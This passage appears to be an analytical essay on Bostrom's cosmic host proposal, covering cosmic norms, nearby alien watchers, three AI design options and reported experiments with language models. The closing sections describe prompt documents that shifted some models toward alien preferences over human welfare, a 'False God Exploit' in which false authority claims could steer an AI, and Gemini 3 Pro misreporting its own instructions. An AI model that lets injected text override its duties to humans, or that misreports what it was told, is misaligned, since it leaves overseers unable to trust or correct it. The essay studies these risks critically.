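The answers may also depend on how one words the question. A reader of Critch's essay pointed out that a civilization happy to steal from outsiders would find "is stealing bad?" an unnatural question. Asked about each case separately, it would readily agree that stealing from its own group is bad and that stealing from outsiders is good. This is awkward for Bostrom because most of the host would see humans as outsiders. Critch's test of scale partly addresses the problem, because a civilization that keeps absorbing larger groups does better with rules that extend to newcomers. But groups that nobody intends to absorb would get much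 less protection.

Humans can probably guess some cosmic norms, but only mild ones. Most human moral traditions already condemn gratuitous harm and praise cooperation. Neither method answers the questions where the host's opinion could change what humans do, such as how much territory a newcomer may take or whether to build superintelligence this decade. A superintelligence might work out more, but it would also lack observations about whether the host exists and what it is like.

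### What a good cosmic citizen would do

Bostrom concludes that humans should design any superintelligence to become a good cosmic citizen, one that respects the host's norms as it grows to its full power. He compares this to parents raising a child to be a good citizen, partly for the child's sake and partly for everyone else's.

The norms might let a good citizen use some of the resources it controls for its own purposes. It might also have a legitimate say in what the norms should be, though it could not decide how large a say. Votes might be allotted by person or by civilization, by the amount of energy each controls, or by age, with older civilizations getting more. Bostrom says that humans should not pick the scheme they find fairest and insist on it. *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* describes how a weak newcomer might gain influence by trading its own resources, receiving an allowance under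 some cosmic welfare rule, or getting a little from a generous member with influence to spare.

If the host's members were in conflict, a good citizen might act as neutral countries sometimes do in human wars, by supporting the laws of war or proposing settlements. Clumsy meddling could make the conflict worse or draw the newcomer into it. Bostrom also suspects that a habit of hard calculation might offend the host, which may judge how a newcomer reached its choice as well as the choice itself. He writes that "game theory may be morally suspect". The remark is odd because his paper relies heavily on agents who predict and respond to each other.

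This proposal need not leave humans with much less. Bostrom observes that human desires are fairly easy to satisfy, since most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of a hundred. If cosmic norms let an AI from Earth keep a thousandth of the galaxies within reach of Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes, it would still have about four million for itself and its makers. Bostrom also suggests that we may want the AI to cherish and look after us, and says that a little might be enough for that.

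The danger is that the AI might get the norms wrong. Bostrom says that an AI fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. He means this to reassure the host, but humans might reasonably ask what such an AI would do if it concluded that the host preferred *them* not to exist. An AI that was a citizen in his looser sense, following norms within limits and keeping purposes of its own, would be safer than one that obeyed its best guess about the host's preferences. Developers could also give cosmic norms a very small weight at first and increase it only as evidence about the host accumulated, while treating the protection of humans as fixed.

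### Whether the host would want superintelligence soon

Bostrom thinks the host may want humans to build superintelligence. If the host doesn't directly control Earth, its norms have little effect here, because humans mostly don't know them, often aren't motivated to follow them, and have almost no power beyond Earth's surface. A superintelligence could understand the norms better and do far more to apply them. It could also trade with other members of the host, though the host might not welcome a quarrelsome superintelligence.

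Bostrom then asks whether the host would prefer superintelligence soon, and considers three effects of delay. The passage of time seems fairly unimportant, since a century is short on an astronomical scale, although about 60 million people die each year, which would matter to a host that cared about them. Delay might also add lives. If the population of digital minds doubles every year, a one-year pause in AI capabilities just before superintelligence could more than double the total time such minds had lived before it arrived.

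Delay's effect on whether anyone ever builds superintelligence seems more important to Bostrom. Natural disasters are very unlikely to end civilization within a few centuries, but new weapons could do it much sooner, and AI that censors dissent and detects lies could let one ideology lock itself in forever. The type of delay also matters. Suppose a developer with a year's lead over its rivals learns how to build superintelligence and waits six months to check its safety mechanisms. That pause can't last long, because the rivals will catch up. But a six-month global moratorium could harden public opinion and create agencies with an interest in extending it.

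The third effect, on the character of the AI, could go either way. More time might let researchers solve alignment, but it might also let unused computing power accumulate, which would make the final stage faster and harder to control. Even if humans aligned the AI with their own values, the host might not prefer the result. If misaligned AIs everywhere end up with the same goal and make up most of the host, its members would welcome another. If misaligned AIs end up with many competing goals that all demand unlimited resources, the host's members would rather have an AI with modest human tastes.

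Because he cannot tell which way the third effect goes, Bostrom rests his tentative conclusion on the second: other things being equal, the host seems to disfavour delays that make it much more likely that nobody ever builds superintelligence. A simple formula shows how much he sets aside. Let P be the probability that humans ever build it, and c the probability that it becomes a good citizen if they do. Suppose a good citizen is worth 1 to the host and a bad one −0.5. The expected value to the host is

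V = P × (c − 0.5 × (1 − c))

Suppose P is 0.9 and c is 0.5, which makes V 0.225. A delay that lowered P to 0.85 and left c unchanged would reduce V to about 0.21. If the same delay also raised c to 0.51, V would be slightly higher than without the delay, and if it raised c to 0.6, V would be 0.34. If c is below one third, V is negative and the host would prefer that nobody ever built the machine. The figures are invented, but on these assumptions a one-point rise in c makes up for a five-point fall in P. Uncertainty about the third effect is therefore a poor reason to decide based on the second alone.

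In his draft, Bostrom says that the host may prefer humans to solve alignment first, as long as waiting does not significantly raise the risk of never building the AI and the result is friendly enough to the host. Mindplex's writer read the draft as a sign that Bostrom was warming to building superintelligence fast, which is a stronger reading than the text supports. Bostrom has since argued about timing on separate grounds. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), a 2026 working paper makes a mathematical case for cautious acceleration, and its title limits it to mundane considerations for people who already exist.

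### A long chain and a small chance

Bostrom's argument requires five things besides the existence of a host. The host's members must reason in ways that others can understand, and at least some of them must be able to coordinate across enormous distances. They must have lasting preferences about places they don't control. Those preferences must give humans a reason to comply, and an AI must be able to find out what they are. If each condition had a 60 percent chance given the previous ones, the chance that all five hold would be about 8 percent. At 90 percent each, it would be about 59 percent. So someone could be almost certain that a host exists and still doubt that it has any bearing on AI.

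It's also possible that none of the civilizations we could ever deal with have agreed on norms yet, even though some civilizations in an infinite universe are older than ours. Humans and their AI would then have nobody to defer to, and might be setting an example that later civilizations inherit. They would have some reason to avoid irreversible choices.

Bostrom's reply does not need the chain to be strong. He thinks cooperation on a cosmic scale deserves some investment if it has even a small chance of working, because a future with some concern for the weak is much better than one with none. His example is saving a bumblebee that has strayed into the house, which he describes as a way of cooperating with the great unknown. He does not think this obliges anyone to multiply the value of one bee by the number they could save and devote their life to saving them, so a remote possibility does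 not take over every decision.

The reply supports deferring to the host only when doing so requires little sacrifice. Building an AI that avoids needless harm, leaves room for others and keeps its options open would probably mean giving up little, and would be sensible even if no host existed. Building one sooner because the host might want it could kill people if the AI turned out badly. A small chance of pleasing the host can justify a small effort, such as carrying a bee to the window, but not that risk.

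## Whether nearby watchers have the cosmic host's authority

A civilization's wishes do not become cosmic norms just because it is the strongest in its neighbourhood. People who discovered watchers near Earth might still easily conclude that they had met the cosmic host, since the watchers would be ancient and immensely strong, as Bostrom expects the host's members to be, and might already have a rule for humans to follow. Bostrom's reasons for deference also change a good deal when the civilization asking for it is nearby.

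### One galaxy and the largest scale

Bostrom's host consists of whoever dominates at the largest scale, which includes other universes if there are any. Watchers who controlled the whole Milky Way would hold one of the roughly 4 billion galaxies that the fastest probes in Armstrong and Sandberg's analysis could reach, and those galaxies may be a vanishingly small part of everything that exists.

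The watchers could still be members of the cosmic host, since Bostrom names galactic civilizations among its possible members, but one member does not have the authority of the whole. They would have a single vote if each civilization had one, or a galaxy's share if votes were allotted by energy. A scheme that favoured older civilizations might give them more votes, but only if they were old by the standards of the cosmos and not just by ours.

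He applies a looser standard to simulators. If our world is a simulation, he counts whoever runs it as a member of the host, even if that operator is a minor figure in its own world. By this standard, power over everything humans can reach is enough, and watchers might nearly qualify. But the host's opinion deserves special respect because it reflects what the dominant minds of the cosmos want or have agreed on. An operator or neighbour that merely controls our surroundings has no claim to respect on that ground.

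Watchers might also not belong to the cosmic host. They could have spread through one galaxy without meeting anybody and know no more about cosmic norms than humans do, or they could know the norms and break them. They could also be agents of a wider agreement, stationed here to apply it. All of these would look the same from Earth. The watchers are like the junior manager in the last section's office analogy, who can punish the worker but may be ignoring head office.

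Bostrom's picture of norms at several levels leaves room for nearby watchers to have a more modest authority. Just as a profession can have its own norms within humanity's, a galaxy might have its own within the cosmic ones. A regional rule would then deserve some respect, as a town's by-laws do, provided it did not contradict the cosmic norms.

### When the host can already reach Earth

Bostrom argues that the host may want superintelligence here because it cannot reach our region directly. If the watchers belong to the host or act for it, that premise is false.

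Let G be the good that a new superintelligence could do for the host in a region the host cannot reach, i the share of that good the watchers can already do themselves, and R the expected harm from a machine that turns out badly. The value of the new machine to the host is

V = (1 − i) × G − R

Suppose G is 1 and R is 0.3. With no watchers, V is 0.7, and the host has a strong reason to want the machine. If the watchers can already do 90 percent of what it would do, V is −0.2, and the host would prefer that humans never built it. V becomes negative when the watchers can do more than 70 percent of the work. The figures are invented, but it is hard to see what a new machine on Earth could do for the host that a civilization millions of years older could not, apart from looking after humans in ways they would accept.

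Nearby watchers would also weaken the case against delaying superintelligence. Bostrom's main worry on the host's behalf is that a long pause might mean nobody ever builds it here. But watchers could build it themselves whenever they liked, so it would hardly matter to the host if humans never did, though it might matter a great deal to humans.

Some of the argument still holds. Watchers who can reach a place don't necessarily control it, and they might hold back out of respect for humans, like parents who won't use a serum on their child. They might then still hope that humans would choose to build a good cosmic citizen. The host might also value another trading partner, or care about the people who would die during a delay. If the watchers are not part of the host, it might have more reason to want a well-behaved superintelligence here, because a power that ignored its norms would control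 the region. But a new superintelligence could hardly dislodge that power, and might start a war by trying.

Nearby watchers also give humans a reason for good conduct that a distant host does not. Bostrom notes that people outside the host's control now may come under it later, for instance when a young civilization meets a more advanced one. If the watchers are already here, that meeting could come soon, and they would have a record of how humans behaved while thinking they were unobserved.

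### Norms and domination

The cosmic host's authority, so far as it has any, comes from norms, which last because many parties expect one another to keep them and would object if one of them didn't. Nearby watchers could have power over Earth without any norm, since domination needs only one party that can easily impose its rule.

One way to tell whether a rule has the cosmic host's authority, or only the watchers' power behind it, is whether it binds the watchers too. If they forbade visible engineering and had left the stars alone for a hundred million years, they would be asking humans to do what they already did. If a civilization that had crossed interstellar space forbade humans to leave the Solar System, its rule would look more like a way to confine them. It also matters whether anybody could hold the watchers to the rule, and whether others would keep following it if the watchers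 lost their power.

A rule can be a norm among some parties and a means of dominating others. Suppose several civilizations had agreed to keep newcomers at home. Each would expect the others to comply, so the rule would be a real norm among them. Humans would have had no part in the agreement and no one to complain to about it, so for them it would be a restriction imposed by force.

Much human law began as conquest, yet people now regard some of it as legitimate. That change from domination usually required rulers to state their rules, give reasons for them and accept limits on themselves, and silent watchers have done none of this. Humans cannot expect one another to follow a rule that nobody has told them about, so any limit the watchers now enforce in secret is domination, even if they mean well.

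### Bostrom's reasons, one at a time

Nearby watchers would give humans a stronger prudential reason to obey, because they could act soon, while a distant host can affect humans only through mutual prediction or at some later time. But this is a reason to obey whatever rules the watchers enforce, which may have nothing to do with cosmic norms. It applies only to conduct the watchers can observe and care about, and it would disappear if humans or their AI became strong enough to ignore them.

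The constitutive reason to defer to the cosmic host, that its norms are part of morality itself, mostly doesn't apply to nearby watchers. One civilization's demand is not a cosmic norm just because the civilization is close and strong. The demand might be evidence of what the norms are, as a police officer's order is evidence of what the law is, but it could also violate them, just as officers sometimes give unlawful orders.

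The epistemic reason to defer to the cosmic host is that older minds probably know more about morality. But Bostrom compares humans with the average or most typical member of the host, and the watchers would be a single example. They would also be unusual, since they chose to stay hidden near a young civilization while others presumably did something else.

How far to trust them depends on their honesty. Suppose honest watchers give the right answer to a hard moral question 90 percent of the time, humans get it right 60 percent of the time, and dishonest watchers say whatever suits them, which happens to be right 20 percent of the time. If h is the chance that they are honest, deferring to them is better than relying on human judgement when

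0.9 × h + 0.2 × (1 − h) > 0.6

This requires h to be above about 57 percent, and nobody has any record from which to estimate it. Bostrom remarks that if existing superintelligences all want high reward for themselves, a new one that wants high reward for itself is no use to them, and they would prefer one that wanted *them* to get high reward. Watchers with self-centred goals would therefore gain by describing obedience to them as good cosmic citizenship, which is some reason to be suspicious if they do.

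Honest watchers could largely avoid the problem by giving arguments that humans could check, as a mathematician can convince a stranger with a proof. Critch's thought experiment would also help, because it does not require trusting any one power. If only a strong neighbour would propose the watchers' rule, humans would have good reason to doubt that it was a cosmic norm.

The remaining moral reasons come from ordinary courtesy and cooperation, and Bostrom's comparisons fit the watchers badly. A guest should follow the house rules because the house belongs to someone else, but humans' ancestors evolved on Earth over billions of years, and the watchers came from elsewhere on almost any account of their arrival. An immigrant should obey the laws of the country she moved to, but people who already live in a country do not acquire a duty to obey a stronger stranger who settles next door.

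As with the distant host, the comparisons fit better once humans expand. If the watchers had kept another star untouched for a hundred million years, a settler arriving there would be something like an immigrant and would have some reason to ask about the local rules first. The strength of that reason depends on whether keeping something untouched for so long creates a claim to it, and human legal systems disagree about that.

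The sleeping compartment example is appealing because a strong passenger yields to the shared wish of weaker ones. The watchers would be the strong party making the request, so by the same reasoning, perhaps they should defer to eight billion humans.

### Watchers who permit great suffering

If aliens are watching Earth, they have let wars and plagues happen, and they have let animals starve and eat one another for hundreds of millions of years. An AI that tried to learn cosmic norms from the watchers' conduct could infer that suffering doesn't matter to the host, or even that the host forbids relieving it.

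The watchers' failure to prevent suffering is poor evidence of what cosmic norms allow, because they could have allowed it for many reasons. They might not want to spoil their observations, they might respect human independence, or they might not care. Respect for independence explains little about why they let animals suffer, since animals have no plans that a rescue would override. If the watchers don't care, they may be violating cosmic norms, so their conduct wouldn't show what those norms are.

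Religious thinkers have long faced the same puzzle about why a good and powerful God allows suffering, and some answer that humans can't see the whole reason. That answer may console a believer, but an AI can't act on it. The mild cosmic norms that humans can guess at, such as avoiding needless harm, all favor relieving suffering. If the AI were wrong about this, the watchers could tell it to stop.

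### Watchers whose demand conflicts with wider norms

Suppose the watchers asked Earth's AI to help them suppress a young civilization around another star, or to hand over conscious computer minds for experiments. Obeying might be prudent, because the watchers would be nearby and known to exist, while the rest of the host would be hypothetical. But nearly any norms that diverse civilizations could share would forbid attacking a harmless neighbour, and an AI that joined in would be a bad cosmic citizen even if it obeyed every order.

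Humans could distinguish demands that limit their own conduct from demands that they help harm others. Giving up colonies under threat would be a great loss to humans but would wrong hardly anyone else. Helping with an attack would wrong its victims, and fear is a much weaker excuse for that. The distinction is imperfect, since staying home might also mean failing to help somebody. But an AI could apply it without knowing anything about the host, and doing so would make threats against Earth less useful to watchers seeking accomplices.

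### Watchers whose silence looks like a rule

Humans would observe silence even if no watchers existed, so silence is weak evidence that non-interference is a cosmic norm which Earth's AI should follow. Somebody might argue for such a norm on the grounds that the watchers never interfere and that such old beings must have good reason. But suppose there is one chance in a thousand that watchers exist, and that they are equally likely to be silent because of a rule, to do research, to hide from enemies, or out of indifference. Then the chance that there are watchers who are silent because of a rule is one in four thousand.

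Even if such a rule existed, it would probably cover less than the argument needs. It would govern how strong civilizations treat young ones they find. That would give an AI from Earth a reason to leave alien life alone, but no reason to withhold medicine from the humans who built it, because those humans would have asked for the medicine.

### Three designs for an AI

Developers who took these arguments seriously could build an AI that answered only to humans, one that directly followed what it presumed to be cosmic norms, or one that answered to humans but kept distant resources uncommitted until people knew more about who else was out there. Bostrom suggests preserving options in this last way, though as advice to humanity and not as a specification for a machine.

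In the following comparison, 1 is the best result that humans could get in a universe without watchers. The numbers are rough judgements:

| Design | No watchers | Friendly watchers | Hostile watchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to humans only | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Follows presumed cosmic norms | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Answers to humans, keeps distant resources uncommitted | 0.999999 | 0.95 | 0.3 |

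An AI that answered only to humans would do best in an empty universe. It might use something that friendly watchers valued before they could object, or provoke hostile ones by expanding early. An AI that followed presumed norms would do worse in an empty universe because it would sometimes sacrifice human interests to a rule it had guessed wrongly. Friendly watchers could correct its guesses, but hostile ones could exploit it more easily than either of the other designs by presenting their own demands as cosmic norms.

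The third design loses almost nothing if the universe is empty, because keeping the stars uncommitted for a thousand years loses only about a millionth of their value at the rate in Bostrom's astronomical waste argument. It need not delay medicine or wealth on Earth. The design beats answering only to humans by 0.15 if the watchers are friendly and by 0.1 if they are hostile. If nine in ten possible watchers are friendly, it is the better choice whenever the chance that watchers exist is above about one in 145,000. If the stars had to stay uncommitted for 10 million years, the loss would be 1 percent, and the chance would need to exceed about 6 percent.

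The second design beats the first only if friendly watchers are more likely than not. If all watchers were friendly, the chance that they existed would have to be above two in three. The best argument for the second design is that an AI loyal to cosmic norms might refuse to take part in a tyrant's cruelty, while a tyrant who controlled an AI that answered only to humans could use it for anything. The first and third designs are both open to this abuse, but developers can forbid cruelty outright, which does not require the AI to hold any opinion about aliens.

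The third design also needs a rule for deciding when people know enough. Without one, the reserve might stay locked forever, or someone could take it by persuading the AI that the time had come. It would also help if the AI wanted little for itself. Bostrom suggests that giving a superintelligence a goal that modest resources can satisfy may be technically easier than aligning it fully with human will. Such an AI would have little motive to take from the reserve, which would matter even if nobody was watching.

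### Anyone could speak for the host

If the host never communicates, anyone can claim to speak for it. A government could claim that cosmic norms require its rule, and a company could claim that the host wants superintelligence soon and that regulators are defying it. Cannon already identifies the host with God, and a church that agreed could claim to have been reporting the host's wishes for centuries. An AI could also claim to speak for the host, sincerely or not, and humans would find it hard to contradict if it understood the subject better than they did.

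False claims would probably far outnumber true ones. Suppose the chance that real watchers send a message this decade is one in 100,000, and the chance that somebody produces a convincing fake is one in ten. Even a test that recognised every real message would have to reject 9,999 of every 10,000 fakes before a message that passed was as likely to be real as fake.

An alien could prove its power by doing something no human could, such as moving an asteroid on request. But a rogue civilization could do the same, so this would not prove that the alien represented the host. Its claim to authority would rest on its word alone unless other civilizations confirmed it and humans could hear from them independently.

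An AI built to obey cosmic norms would therefore have an obvious vulnerability. Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro called it the "False God Exploit" in conversations described in *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a 2026 series of experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 raised a related objection, that appeals to the cosmic host are a way to avoid politics. That worry is fair, because people who disagree about how fast to build AI, or who should own it, can argue and vote, but they cannot vote on what a silent host wants.

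### How language models respond to instructions about the host

The same experiments tested whether current language models would favour the host if instructed to in a document. ECL (evidential cooperation in large worlds) applies the evidential reasoning described earlier to cooperation with distant agents who think alike.

The experimenter first wrote a 37-clause imitation of Anthropic's published constitution, a list of principles for its models to follow. Language models playing six moral philosophers then proposed amendments to each clause. According to the project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the six were a Kantian, a consequentialist, a contractualist, a virtue ethicist, a member of Japan's Kyoto School and a delegate for the cosmic host. Another model merged the amendments into a single document, once assuming a 10 percent chance that the host exists and once assuming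 a 90 percent chance.

The tested models read one of these documents, or none, and then responded to 30 dilemmas that other models had written based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each dilemma, they chose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following the host's preferences. Most tests were run three times, giving 90 answers per model and document.

Without a document, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's preferences 18 percent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus models did so 3 to 7 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 between 0 and 11 percent. The 90 percent document raised Gemini's figure by 17 percentage points, while the 10 percent document lowered it by 15, almost to zero. GPT-5.4 hardly moved, and GPT-5.1 chose the host less often than before. The same document affected three Claude models differently:

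| Model | Change in choices for human welfare | Change in choices for reducing suffering | Change in choices for the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 points | +15 points | +4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 points | +5 points | +10 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 points | 0 | +3 points |

A change of 3 points is about three answers in ninety, which could easily be chance. Gemini's 17-point change is about five of the thirty dilemmas. This is more convincing, particularly because the 10 percent document moved its answers the other way, but the sample is still small. Even with the 90 percent document, Gemini 3 Pro ranked the host's preferences last in 53 percent of cases, down from 66 percent. Most of the other models ranked them last almost every time.

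Gemini might have been reacting to talk of aliens rather than to the argument. To check, the experimenter wrote another document with no aliens, simulations or cosmic language, which only told the model to choose policies it would want similar agents everywhere to follow. With this document, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host 25 points more often than with no document, a larger effect than the cosmic document had. Its replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro, shifted by 26 points with the new document and 12 with the cosmic one.

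This suggests that the reasoning about policies had its own effect, but the documents also differed in another way: the cosmic document gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering, and the new one didn't. In one dilemma, a machine served cosmic cooperation while trillions of simulated beings suffered intensely. Several models favoured the host when they had no document, but chose to prevent the suffering after reading the 90 percent document. The version of the Chinese model Qwen 3 that reasons at length before answering used the host's own logic to justify this choice, saying that if agents everywhere accepted such suffering, none could trust the others enough to cooperate. The version that answered without lengthy reasoning kept the machine running.

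The experimenter also used questions based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that separates people who count only what their acts cause from people who also count what their acts reveal. Cooperation with an unreachable host requires the second view. Gemini 3 Pro's answers moved 29 points towards that view after it read the 90 percent document, while Claude Opus 4.5's moved 12 points and GPT-5.1's moved 6. OLMo 3.1, an open model, had favoured the host much more in the dilemmas after reading the documents, by about 30 points in its reasoning version. But that version gave mostly confused answers to the Newcomb questions, so its shift towards the host is poor evidence that it followed the argument.

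When two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 debated Bostrom's paper, the copy instructed to be slightly more sympathetic to it gave up its side by about the twenty-fourth turn. Both copies ended by arguing firmly for human oversight and against trusting external authorities. Gemini 3 Pro generated a different objection, that Bostrom's proposal bets humanity's future on the universe being "a polite society" and that an AI trained to expect friendly neighbours might advertise its location to hostile ones.

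In a panel discussion with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro insisted that its instructions gave the host a 90 percent chance, when they gave roughly 10 percent, and it produced wording to match. The other two models repeatedly quoted the real text back. In one of two runs, Gemini never corrected itself and accused them of "hallucinating a more comfortable document". The experimenter could not reproduce the error later and suspects a fault in that version of the model. It is still a small example of an AI sincerely misreporting what a higher authority had said. The other models could check the text in this case, but nobody could check a message from the host.

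The differences between companies may reflect training more than any view about the cosmos. *Is friendly AI an attractor?* tested how 22 models from five companies would want to change themselves. All of them rejected clearly harmful changes, but their other preferences differed sharply by company. The write-up of the cosmic host experiments acknowledges other weaknesses. Models wrote both the dilemmas and the documents, and the documents were only supplied as text in a prompt. Training a model on them might have a much stronger effect. Nobody has yet tried a scrambled document of the same length, which would show whether Gemini responds to the reasoning or to anything that sounds like it.

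The results raise a problem for developers who would design a model to follow presumed cosmic norms. If a page of text can change how often a model sides with the host, anybody who can write to its prompt can influence what it thinks the host wants. The models that resisted would be harder to exploit this way, but their resistance may come from habit, so good evidence that the host was real might not move them either.
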